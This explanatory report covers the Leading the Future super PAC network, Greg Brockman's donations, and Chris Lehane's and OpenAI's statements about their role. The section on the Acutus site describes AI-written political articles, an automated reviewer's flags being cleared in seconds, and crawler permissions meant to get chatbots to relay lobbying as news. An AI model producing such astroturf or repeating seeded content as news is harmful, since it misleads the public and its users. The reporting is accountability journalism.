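# Chris Lehane, OpenAI and the Leading the Future super PAC

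## What is Leading the Future, and who are Chris Lehane and Greg Brockman?

Leading the Future is a political committee that spends AI industry money on American elections. In May 2026, Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, told the news service WP Intelligence that OpenAI was not "so much into the tactics" of the committee. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, the remark drew attention because Lehane had advised on setting up the committee, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given it $25 million.

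Leading the Future (LTF) is a super PAC launched in August 2025. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. LTF's backers want AI companies to follow one light set of federal rules instead of a different law in every state, and LTF spends money to elect politicians who agree and defeat those who don't.

### What a super PAC may and may not do

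PAC stands for political action committee. A traditional PAC can give money directly to candidates. A super PAC can't give candidates anything, but it can spend unlimited amounts. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, calls super PACs "independent expenditure-only" committees. Under the rules in the FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs*, individuals, corporations, labor unions and other PACs can give super PACs unlimited amounts.

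This arrangement dates from 2010. That January, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations and unions could spend unlimited amounts on elections. Later that year, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the caps on donations to groups that spend only independently of candidates, as USAFacts explains in *Super PAC definition*.

An independent expenditure is money spent on a message that calls for the election or defeat of a candidate, without coordinating with any candidate or party. In the wording reproduced in Hobnob Blog's *From the Congressional Glossary*, the spender may not act in concert with a candidate, a campaign or a party, or at their request or suggestion.

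That test concerns candidates and parties, not donors. A donor could call a super PAC's managers every morning to propose a target and ask for a harsher or gentler advertisement, and the spending would still be legally "independent" as long as no campaign was involved. LTF's expenditures therefore count as independent whether or not anyone at OpenAI steers it.

A super PAC can raise unlimited money but must publicly report its donors. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*, it must register with the FEC, keep records and file public reports, and it may not accept money from foreign nationals or federal contractors. A donor can be an organization with donors of its own, however, and in that case the original source of the money may not become public, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

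The usual organization for this purpose is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after a paragraph of the tax code. It can do political advocacy and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. It can run an "issue ad" that names a candidate and praises or condemns that candidate's record on AI. According to the news site NOTUS, if the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file an annual tax return showing the total it raised. Broadcast ads close to an election have some additional reporting requirements. A network with both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4) can therefore choose, for each ad, how much the public will learn about who paid for it.

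### The network and the people who run it

LTF is a network of this kind. It launched publicly on August 25, 2025. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* listed its founding backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Brockman, the AI search company Perplexity, and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale. Lonsdale co-founded the data analysis company Palantir.

In its launch press release, LTF committed to opposing "policies that stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and the politicians who support them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reported that LTF would start work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and would back both Democrats and Republicans. LTF launched when it did because the House had passed a ten-year moratorium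 on state AI laws earlier that year and the Senate had killed it. LTF's managers complained of a "patchwork" of state regulation and asked for a national framework instead. NOTUS calls that phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. The technical term is preemption, which means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

The network has four main parts. The parent super PAC, also called Leading the Future, collects the money and passes much of it to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. This lets the same donors work in both parties' primaries at once. The fourth part is Build American AI, a 501(c)(4). Smaller parts include American Mission Florida, a state committee that received $3 million from the parent in early 2026, and Building the Future, which supports candidates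 who favor data centers and began running ads only in mid-October 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of political money.

Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run LTF together. Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Nathan Leamer leads Build American AI. He was a vice president at Targeted Victory, and the nonprofit's legal president, Jill Barclay, was a managing director there, as Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found from company filings. The network is mostly a group of political professionals who already knew one another and took on a new client.

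Build American AI appeared in October 2025. A person familiar with its plans told reporters that it would spend eight figures on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Leamer later oversaw a $10 million campaign for preemption, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it*. LTF's records show that it gave Build American AI $500,000 in 2025. If the campaign cost close to $10 million, most of the money came from other sources, which the law does not require Build American AI to disclose.

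### Who gave the money, and when

For the super PACs the records are good. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which the parent committee filed with the FEC on January 30, 2026, covers the period from August 15 to the end of December 2025. It contains just four contributions:

- $25 million from a16z on August 22, half of it attributed to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz
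- $100,000 from Perplexity on the same day
- $12.5 million from Greg Brockman on September 12
- $12.5 million from Anna Brockman, also on September 12

The Brockmans' $25 million arrived on September 12, 2025, eighteen days after the launch. Citation Needed, which uses FEC data, gives the same date. The gift counts toward the 2026 election cycle, which covers both 2025 and 2026, so it can look like a 2026 contribution. The tracker shows no later gift to LTF from either of them, and Brockman eventually decided not to give a second $25 million.

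Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million on February 11, 2026. That was all the money LTF raised in the first quarter, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April. It brought total contributions to the parent committee to $75.1 million. About two thirds came from a16z and its founders, about one third from the Brockmans, and the remaining $100,000 from Perplexity. The other backers named in the launch publicity gave much less. Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission.

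Press reports have used several different totals for all this, and the totals measure different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | August 2025 | The funding LTF announced at its launch, most of it not yet received |
| $50.3 million | End of 2025 | The parent committee's receipts in its FEC report, including about $210,000 in bank interest |
| $125 million | January 2026 | LTF's own figure for the whole network, nonprofits included, for the second half of 2025 |
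| More than $140 million | April 2026 | LTF's own running total for itself and its affiliates |
| About $75 million | From February 2026 | Contributions that the parent committee has received and reported to the FEC |

The launch figure consisted mostly of pledges, meaning money promised but not yet received and reported as contributions. On August 25 the parent committee had $25.1 million, and neither of its affiliated super PACs has ever reported an outside gift large enough to make up the difference.

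The $125 million is harder to break down because some of it may be in Build American AI, where outsiders can't see it. Excluding transfers between the three super PACs, outside donors had given them about $51 million by the end of 2025, so about $74 million of the claimed total doesn't appear in FEC reports. LTF also told NOTUS that the network had $70 million in cash at the start of 2026. The three super PACs held about $50 million of that, and Build American AI presumably held the other $20 million or so. That leaves more than $50 million unaccounted for. Either the nonprofit side of the network spent that much in under five months, when its one known big campaign cost $10 million, or donors had promised the money but not yet paid it. The second explanation seems much more likely. The $140 million total builds on the $125 million, so it probably includes unpaid pledges too.

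The Brockmans' share of the network's funding is better measured against the $75 million, because they had actually paid their money and the $140 million total seems to include other people's promises. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group hostile to LTF, used the $75 million figure in June 2026 when it put their share at about a third. Their share of $140 million would be closer to a sixth.

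Most of the parent committee's spending has gone to its two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission. It sent each of them $5 million in December 2025, another $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million in the second, which left it with $31.5 million at midyear, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Citation Needed argues that this layering obscures where the money came from. That seems a little strong for the super PACs, since a voter who looks up Think Big finds Leading the Future as its main donor, and a second search turns up Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. But the money can't be traced past Build American AI.

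### Brockman and Lehane

Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI and is its president. Before this cycle's gifts, chief executive Sam Altman and the policy staff, rather than Brockman, publicly represented the company in politics. In 2025 Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. OpenAI says that both this gift and the money for LTF were given in a "personal capacity", meaning that they came from Brockman and his wife, not the company.

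Lehane's career in politics explains much of why people in Washington connect him with LTF. The two fullest accounts of that career agree on the main facts, though neither is neutral. Lapowsky's profile, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, draws on 18 interviews, including some with admirers. It ran in Transformer, whose publisher has received funding from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that has plainly made up its mind.

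Lehane joined the Clinton White House in the mid-1990s, where he and Mark Fabiani handled the response to the Whitewater investigation into the Clintons' past property dealings. Their method was to release so many documents that reporters would struggle to condense them into a damaging story. It earned them the nickname "Masters of Disaster", which Lehane later used as the title of a book on damage control. One of the book's ten commandments is to respond with overwhelming force. After serving as deputy manager of Al Gore's presidential campaign, Lehane set up a consultancy with Fabiani in 2001 for clients with public image problems, including the cyclist Lance Armstrong.

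He moved to the technology industry in 2015, as head of global policy and public affairs at Airbnb, the home rental company. San Francisco was then considering a ballot measure, Proposition F, that threatened Airbnb's business there. Lehane spent heavily and organized both hosts and guests to pressure the city's politicians. He seems to have concluded that a company with a regulatory problem should fight it as an election campaign, with voters, money and opponents who have something to lose. In a talk at Amherst College, he said there should be "some type of price" for people who take shots at you, at least having their motives exposed.

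In 2022 Lehane joined Haun Ventures, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and in 2023 he joined the advisory council of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. He has been on Coinbase's board since 2024. He helped set up Fairshake during these years.

Lehane's work for OpenAI began in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman and Lehane advised him as a consultant. By Lapowsky's account, he joined the staff in early 2024 as vice president of public works, though the Revolving Door Project dates his official arrival to August. That August he took over global policy from Anna Makanju, a former Obama administration official who had courted lawmakers more gently. He has since become chief global affairs officer, in charge of the company's dealings with governments worldwide. Some of the staff learned about his past only in October 2024, when the *New Yorker* published a long article on Fairshake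 and his part in it. One former employee told Lapowsky that colleagues were stunned.

### Fairshake, the model

Fairshake pooled money from cryptocurrency companies and investors for the 2024 elections. Coinbase and a16z were major contributors. Maio's *The Shell Game* puts Fairshake's spending through that cycle at $193 million, a very large sum for an industry that few voters thought about.

LTF set out to copy the way Fairshake used that money. Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties, through one affiliate for Republicans, Defend American Jobs, and another for Democrats, Protect Progress. It also picked a few opponents and spent so much against them that every other politician would notice. In California it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running in the Senate primary, who lost. In Ohio it helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry.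 According to the newsletter Obsolete, its ads never mentioned cryptocurrency and used whatever attack worked best in each race. Alongside the super PAC, a group called Stand With Crypto graded candidates on their support for the industry.

It is hard to say how much Fairshake's money mattered in those two races, since Porter and Brown both had other troubles. But the strategy does not depend on that, because if a senator believes that voting against an industry will lead to a $10 million campaign against him, the industry gets its result without spending anything on him. An unnamed operative told the *New Yorker*, in much coarser language, that anyone even slightly critical of crypto could expect to lose their career. The next Congress passed a major law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, which are digital currencies that hold a fixed value.

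LTF adopted most of this design. It has the same split by party as Fairshake, and the two share a spokesman and a large donor, a16z. Build American AI has sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy, which Transformer took as a sign that grades might follow. LTF also announced its first target early and loudly. It chose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety bill. Bores told Lapowsky that LTF was so public about it in order to scare off anyone else considering a similar bill. Bores isn't a neutral source, but his account fits what Fairshake had done. So does one LTF ad, which attacked him over immigration enforcement because he had once worked for Palantir, and didn't mention his AI bill.

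LTF differs from its model, Fairshake, in that OpenAI has not openly funded it as a company, as Coinbase did Fairshake. On the other side of the AI debate, OpenAI's rival Anthropic gave $20 million in its own name to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favors AI safety rules. LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, says that OpenAI has never funded any of the super PACs or nonprofits in the network. Build American AI does not publish a list of donors that could be used to check this. The parent committee's report for 2025 does not list OpenAI as a contributor and mentions the company only once, as Greg Brockman's employer.

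## What did Lehane and OpenAI say about the super PAC?

In February 2026, before it had said much about LTF, OpenAI said it would not donate to political committees, including super PACs, because it wanted direct oversight of its political spending. According to Maio, Lehane gave that reason to both staff and CNN. When Transformer asked OpenAI about LTF, the company passed the questions to LTF, which didn't respond. In May OpenAI began to respond directly, and by June 4 its press office, Lehane, Brockman and Altman had all spoken publicly about LTF or money for the midterms.

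### The statements in May

A spokesman told the *New York Times* in May that OpenAI and the super PAC were separate. Obsolete quotes the spokesman as adding that OpenAI had proposed "some of the strongest kids' safety regulations in the country", which has no bearing on who runs the super PAC.

The same month, *Wired* published an article by Taylor Lorenz about Build American AI, which was paying influencers to warn their followers about Chinese AI. A spokesperson told Lorenz that OpenAI had no corporate affiliation with LTF or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". This denial was broader than the one to the *Times*, since "any other support" would include advice, staff time and introductions.

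Lehane discussed LTF in at least three interviews, with WP Intelligence, *Wired* and Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress. *Wired* published its interview around May 22. In June, Transformer dated all three only to "recent weeks".

The remark about tactics comes from the WP Intelligence interview. Transformer quotes only the words "so much into the tactics" and makes OpenAI the subject of the sentence, while other accounts have Lehane speaking about himself. The quotation doesn't show which is right because it leaves out the subject. Lehane may well have said "we", which a reporter could fairly render either way. Transformer's version seems more likely, since he was speaking as an OpenAI executive, but Transformer also writes that Lehane himself was displeased with some of LTF's activities. If he was speaking for OpenAI, the remark was public criticism of LTF's methods by the company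 rather than one political professional's judgment of others' work.

The most detailed account is Lehane's interview with Max Zeff in *Wired*. Zeff reported that Lehane had "helped set up" LTF. Lehane told him that he was "not involved" in its day-to-day operations or decisions and had given it no feedback on its efforts since the launch. He said he had tried to "let them be their own independent outside thing" and had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly tried to make clear, including in internal blog posts for employees, that it did not directly fund any super PACs.

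According to Maio, Lehane told Punchbowl that LTF was "an independent thing that runs on its own". Maio also writes that Lehane, when asked, couldn't name a policy on which OpenAI and LTF disagreed, and that he said LTF's agenda "would be ideal if you could wave a magic wand". There is reason to doubt that this last remark, which would be a damaging admission, was about LTF's agenda. Bordelon (2026) reports in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, an interview that Politico published on May 20, that Lehane said it would be great to "wave a magic wand" and pass a federal law.

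Lehane may have used the phrase twice, as people who give many interviews do. But Maio's essay has other mistakes. Maio puts the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. in 2024, a year too early, and describes New York's RAISE Act as awaiting a vote, though the state had passed it months earlier. So Maio's account of what Lehane couldn't answer needs better support.

In a June press release accusing OpenAI of lying about its part in creating LTF, the Tech Oversight Project quoted Lehane as saying "That's not OpenAI." The group wrote that he had said it "just weeks ago" but named no outlet, so the remark could come from one of these interviews or from another occasion. It adds little to what the spokespeople had already said.

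### The post of June 1

On May 28, Build American AI announced support for an Illinois AI bill but criticized its requirement for outside audits of the most advanced models. The same day, Brockman denied that OpenAI was funding LTF and said the money came from him and his wife personally, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

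On Monday, June 1, OpenAI published its fullest statement, a post of just over 400 words titled *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). Employees had pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the company's relationship with LTF. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed the post for them on the day it came out. The post appeared under the heading of Global Affairs, Lehane's department, and named only OpenAI as its author.

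OpenAI wrote that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape the future of AI, and that companies building the technology should be clear about how they try to influence policy. It said that many tech companies have their own PACs or fund existing ones, but that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no PAC funded by its employees. It said it would be transparent if that changed.

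The company also said employees were free to donate to political organizations or advise them in their personal capacities. It said these employees spoke for themselves, but recognized that their involvement could "raise questions about what OpenAI believes". It then mentioned LTF for the first time, acknowledging the Brockmans' support and repeating that any engagement with LTF had been personal. OpenAI wrote that it "does not direct the activities of LTF" and has no "visibility into their operations".

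The next sentence was in bold: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." OpenAI had a practical reason to want that in writing. In a warning to OpenAI's staff quoted in Obsolete, Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, said that congressional offices routinely describe what LTF wants as what "OpenAI wants", because OpenAI executives fund it.

In the last paragraph, OpenAI said other groups should be clear about their policy views, honest about whom they represent, and avoid "tactics like astroturfing that obscure the real choices facing policymakers and the public". Astroturfing means presenting a paid or organized campaign as spontaneous public opinion. OpenAI didn't name LTF here, but most readers would have seen the connection after Lorenz's article on the influencers. Transformer reported that at least one employee read it as criticism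 of LTF. OpenAI ended by promising to argue for regulation, safety testing and public accountability "in our own name".

OpenAI's post didn't mention Lehane. Its passage on employees who advise political organizations fits his role in LTF's creation but doesn't disclose it. Transformer criticized the omission. When its reporter asked for comment, a spokeswoman said that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" and had no current involvement. She also said that neither OpenAI nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

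### Altman and the midterms

Altman had meetings at the White House and with members of Congress from both parties on Wednesday, June 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Heads to Capitol Hill, White House for Meetings* (2026). The next day, the news aggregator Techmeme carried a headline saying that he had no plans to put money into the 2026 midterms, followed by a reminder that OpenAI had tried to distance itself from Leading the Future.

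The headline of Latent Space's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from PAC, says no plans for midterm donations* (2026) goes further than the Techmeme headline that the article reproduces. The Techmeme headline attributes only the point about money to Altman. It doesn't include his opinion of LTF, its tactics or Brockman's gift, and it leaves unclear whether he meant his own money or the company's.

If Altman meant his own donations, he was presumably talking about future ones. Gizmodo reported that in 2025 he gave $7,000 to the Mark Warner Victory Fund and $6,600 to Virginia's Democratic Party. Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, was up for re-election in 2026, so Altman had already put a little money into the midterms. Saying he had "no plans" also left him free to give more later.

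### What "no funding" covers

Nobody at OpenAI quite denied that the company had anything to do with LTF, though together these statements can sound like such a denial. The company made several narrower claims, some of which would rule out much more involvement than others.

OpenAI's claim that it has not given money to LTF is its firmest, because a single payment would disprove it. In the June 1 post, OpenAI denied giving to super PACs, candidates and campaigns. That denial does not cover Build American AI, which is a 501(c)(4), but the statements to Lorenz and Transformer do.

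Obsolete saw significance in the word "directly" in Zeff's report of what OpenAI had told its employees about funding super PACs. The word might hint at indirect funding, or it might just distinguish OpenAI's money from the Brockmans'. Zeff was paraphrasing, so Lehane may not have used the word.

The spokeswoman's assurance about the Brockmans and Build American AI doesn't rule out indirect funding. Even if the Brockmans never gave to the nonprofit directly, money they had given to LTF could have helped fund LTF's own gift to it in 2025.

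Similarly, even if the Brockmans gave their own money in a "personal capacity", they could still have given it to help OpenAI. Brockman came close to saying so in February, when he told *Wired* that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission. Teddy Schleifer, a *New York Times* reporter, has argued that the whole point of such an arrangement is to let the company "have it both ways", disowning an executive's gift when it causes trouble and claiming it when convenient.

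### What "no direction" and "no visibility" cover

If OpenAI chose LTF's targets or approved its ads, it would plainly be directing LTF. It is less clear that OpenAI would be directing LTF if the group's managers only asked Brockman's opinion before a big decision. They might not even need to ask, because if they hope for another $25 million, they have good reason to work out what the donor would like.

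OpenAI's denial is also in the present tense and refers only to the company. It therefore doesn't cover the months in 2025 when Lehane and others were discussing how to set up LTF, or any request Brockman might make as a private donor.

The claim of no visibility would rule out more than a claim of no control, because a company can know what a group is planning without giving it orders. But Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given LTF $25 million and can presumably find out how it is spending the money. OpenAI could reply that he knows this only as a private citizen, but he would still know it at work. The company did not write that Brockman and Lehane lacked inside knowledge of LTF's operations.

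This claim is consistent with Lehane's dislike of the tactics. He didn't need inside information to form that opinion, because LTF's ads were on television and journalists had reported on the influencer campaign.

### What Lehane claimed about his own part

Lehane was more specific about his role in the super PAC than OpenAI was about its own. As Zeff reported it, Lehane's "not involved" applied to day-to-day operations and decisions at the time of the interview. Someone who offered strategic advice every few months could truthfully say the same.

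Lehane's claim to have given no feedback since the launch closes most of that gap. It covers the whole period from August 2025 to the interview, and a single email from him to Moffatt or Vlasto about how the campaign was going would disprove it. Even if true, the claim wouldn't rule out conversations with them about other things, or opinions that reached LTF through Brockman. In the same few weeks, Lehane was also telling a news service what he thought of LTF's tactics, and LTF's managers could have read his comments.

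None of this denies that he had a part in creating LTF. Zeff's phrase "helped set up" suggests a larger part than the spokeswoman's "consulted", which could mean only that the founders asked him questions.

Lehane's remark about advising Brockman "in a very general way" is the hardest to test. In it, OpenAI's top political strategist concedes that he talked to Brockman about spending that the company describes as purely personal. In the quotes published by Transformer and Obsolete, Lehane doesn't say whether LTF came up in those conversations or whether he recommended it. General advice might mean explaining the difference between a PAC and a super PAC, or it might mean telling Brockman that the AI industry could use its own Fairshake.

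### What disliking the tactics leaves open

Someone could dislike LTF's tactics, because they find an attack ad crude or expect it to backfire, and still want LTF to win. Lehane, who had helped to set up Fairshake, may have objected because he thought LTF was doing the same job badly, rather than on moral grounds. "Not so much into" is also very mild language from someone whose own book recommends responding with overwhelming force.

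In the quoted remarks from May and June, neither Lehane nor OpenAI objected to LTF's main aim, a single federal framework. Lehane's comment to Bordelon about the magic wand suggests that he would have welcomed a federal law, though he and LTF might have wanted different things in it.

### What they did not say

In the quotations, Lehane doesn't say which tactics he disliked. He could have meant the ads about Bores's work for Palantir, the paid influencers, or LTF's decision to make such a public example of Bores. The company's sentence about astroturfing is more specific, but Lehane may have had other tactics in mind when he spoke to WP Intelligence.

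Lehane also didn't say that he had asked LTF to stop. He told Zeff that he had given no feedback, which implies that he hadn't asked by the time of that interview. If both of his remarks are accurate, he disliked what LTF was doing and told reporters so, but not LTF.

Campaign finance law would not have stopped Lehane from complaining to LTF. He may have felt that LTF's independence required him to stay silent. That view has some merit, because even asking LTF to behave better would have weakened OpenAI's claim that it doesn't direct LTF. But his silence also left LTF to learn of his objections from the press, even though he was the OpenAI executive best placed to raise them.

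Neither Lehane nor OpenAI said that anyone at the company had asked Brockman to withdraw his support. This mattered because, as Maio notes, a source had told *Wired* that the Brockmans had committed another $25 million to LTF for 2026. In the June 1 post, OpenAI defended its employees' freedom to make such gifts and didn't mention any further money from the Brockmans. The newsletter Obsolete later asked whether Lehane or Brockman had told LTF to stop its "dirty tricks", and whether they were really powerless to redirect it. OpenAI did not respond to the newsletter's request for comment.

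## Which tactics drew objections?

Lehane never said which of LTF's tactics he disliked, but several possibilities were public by late May 2026. LTF's affiliates had run attack ads on subjects unrelated to AI. Reporters had linked the network to a news site that used bots as reporters and to a campaign that paid influencers to talk about China. A watchdog group had accused the network's super PACs of hiding whom they were paying. In June, two reporters exposed anonymous X accounts tied to the network, including one that posed as a menacing opponent of AI.

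The network has admitted that vendors working for it used the news site and ran the X accounts. But the evidence for the influencer campaign comes from Taylor Lorenz's reporting, and the hidden payments are alleged.

### Candidate ads that leave out AI

Most of LTF's election work is ordinary advertising that anyone can look up in Google's archive of political ads. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for the news outlet Bellingcat, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. In Utah, Think Big ran an ad saying that Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate for Congress, could be trusted because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The same donors paid for both ads, and neither ad mentioned AI.

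Leaving AI out of the ads makes sense, as leaving out cryptocurrency did for Fairshake. Voters need a reason to prefer the candidate, and AI is a bad one because polls show that voters in both parties distrust it. Politicians can learn from FEC filings and the news who paid for an ad, so it influences them whatever its subject is.

LTF used this method against an opponent in its ad about Bores and Palantir. Democratic primary voters in New York might well have liked Bores's AI bill, but they were unlikely to admire his work for a company involved in immigration enforcement. The choice was a little brazen, because Lonsdale, one of LTF's backers, had helped create Palantir.

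Nobody disputes that these ads ran or who paid for them. Running such ads is also the most ordinary of the disputed practices. Koltai found that super PACs funded by Public First Action, LTF's rival, also ran ads that seemed friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. In Texas, one of them supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and another supported the Democrat Colin Allred, again without mentioning AI. Any objection to LTF's ads on this ground therefore applies to the safety side's ads too.

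The networks later became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. After the New York primary, LTF's network spent modestly and mostly in safe seats, where money is unlikely to change who wins but may still earn the winner's gratitude.

### The companies that Think Big and American Mission pay

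Voters can find out that Think Big paid for an ad, but they have a much harder time finding out whom it paid to make the ad. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on campaign finance law, filed a complaint about this with the FEC on May 5, 2026. According to its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), Think Big and American Mission sent their payments through shell companies set up to conceal how they were spending their money.

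Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that each super PAC had sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two corporations registered in Delaware, a total of over $10 million in the first months of 2026. The corporations are Summit Ridge Media Group, linked to American Mission, and Lantern Production Consultants, linked to Think Big. Both had registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centers as their official locations.

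The complaint concerns where LTF's money went. A super PAC has to tell the FEC whom it pays, how much and what for. Usually its reports name the firms that film its ads, buy the airtime and send text messages to voters. If the super PAC pays a single company, which then pays all the others, its reports name only that company. Outsiders can't tell who made the ads, what they cost, or whether any of the money went to consultants with ties to LTF's managers, a natural question given Moffatt's background in consulting.

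The law leaves room for a defense, since a committee that hires an advertising agency normally doesn't have to report every camera crew the agency hires. The case will probably depend on whether Summit Ridge and Lantern do real work or only pass money along. Their shared registration date and mail centers suggest that they only pass money along but don't prove it, since many genuine small firms register in Delaware and use mail centers. The stronger evidence is that two companies formed only the year before were receiving nearly all of the super PACs' money.

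The Campaign Legal Center (2026) named Vlasto as a respondent in its complaint because he is Think Big's treasurer, the officer legally responsible for its reports. According to the complaint, the network had by then spent more than $2.4 million on ads attacking Bores.

The filing is an advocacy group's accusation, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The FEC can dismiss a complaint, investigate it or negotiate a penalty, and it keeps the matter confidential until it closes the case. A lack of news would therefore not indicate that the FEC had dropped the complaint or was making progress on it.

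### The Acutus news site

The Wire by Acutus was a website offering what it called "expert-sourced journalism". In April 2026, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* showed that AI had written most of it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, published the investigation on the group's news site, Model Republic.

Johnston started from an email that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had received from an Acutus reporter named Michael Chen. Chen wanted a comment on an AI bill in Tennessee and would accept it only in writing. Johnston could find no sign that Chen existed. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, Chen had already written to the group, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

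Acutus launched on December 29, 2025, and published 94 articles in under four months, with no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran all of them through Pangram, an AI-writing detector. It classified 69 percent as entirely AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written.

AI detectors make mistakes, but Johnston had better evidence in the site's own code, which any visitor could read. It included a form to give the AI background information, a button to generate a story draft, and settings for an "AI interviewer" and a "reporter agent". Public editing records showed that an automated reviewer flagged problems in each draft and someone then marked them resolved, typically with 44 seconds between the first and the last. The operators published 42 of the articles while the reviewer still rated them overall as needing revision.

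At least one person, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, answered Acutus's questions in good faith. He wrote that he had been pleased to share his thoughts with "a number of independent journalists". Johnston also found signs that the operators wanted AI models to read the site, including permissions for particular AI web crawlers. A chatbot that drew on an Acutus article could have presented a lobbyist's argument to its users as news.

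Some of the articles went beyond argument. One was about John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had said on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus listed the clients of Sherman's video production firm, which was unrelated to the podcast, and said it had asked each of them whether they planned to keep working with him. That looks more like an attempt to cost a critic his income than reporting.

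Johnston's evidence about who was behind the site is weaker. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had quoted Hynes as an expert, and its articles often suited Novus's clients. In January it attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that manage prescription drug coverage, ten days before Trump signed a law reforming them. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group and a Novus client, had lobbied for that law. Targeted Victory, the consulting firm that Moffatt co-founded, was also a Novus client.

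The evidence that Novus had something to do with Acutus is decent. The evidence connecting Acutus with LTF is much weaker, because a firm can appear on Novus's client list without having bought any articles, and Targeted Victory has many clients besides LTF. Futurism's *Pressing Matter*, which covered the findings, called the link "not a smoking gun". Johnston also had a personal stake in the investigation. He wrote that an anonymous X account called Doomer Daylight, which he associated with the same political operation, had been targeting him.

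In a statement quoted by Obsolete, LTF replied that it had not known of Acutus before the article appeared and did not use it, but that an outside vendor working for it seemed to have done so "without our knowledge". LTF said it had ended the vendor's engagement. There is no public evidence that anyone at LTF knew about the vendor's use of Acutus.

The headline of Johnston's article goes further, saying that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding" the site, Acutus. LTF paid a vendor that used Acutus, but nobody has shown how much of LTF's money, if any, reached the site. Only about 15 percent of the articles concerned AI. Others promoted the drug industry, cryptocurrency, natural gas and several Republican Senate campaigns, so LTF's vendor was probably one customer among several. Johnston also wondered whether Acutus ran on OpenAI's models, which would break OpenAI's rules against using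 its products for political campaigning, but he had no evidence of which models it used.

OpenAI also distanced itself from Acutus, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). In August, Acutus was still online but had published nothing since Johnston exposed it.

### The influencers and Chinese AI

Build American AI's influencer campaign became public when Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers the influencer business, wrote in *Wired* in May that its recruiters had offered her money.

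Lorenz reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message that China's technological rise was a threat. A staff member at SM4, the agency that ran the campaign, told her the goal was to shift public debate subtly by presenting Chinese progress in AI as a risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

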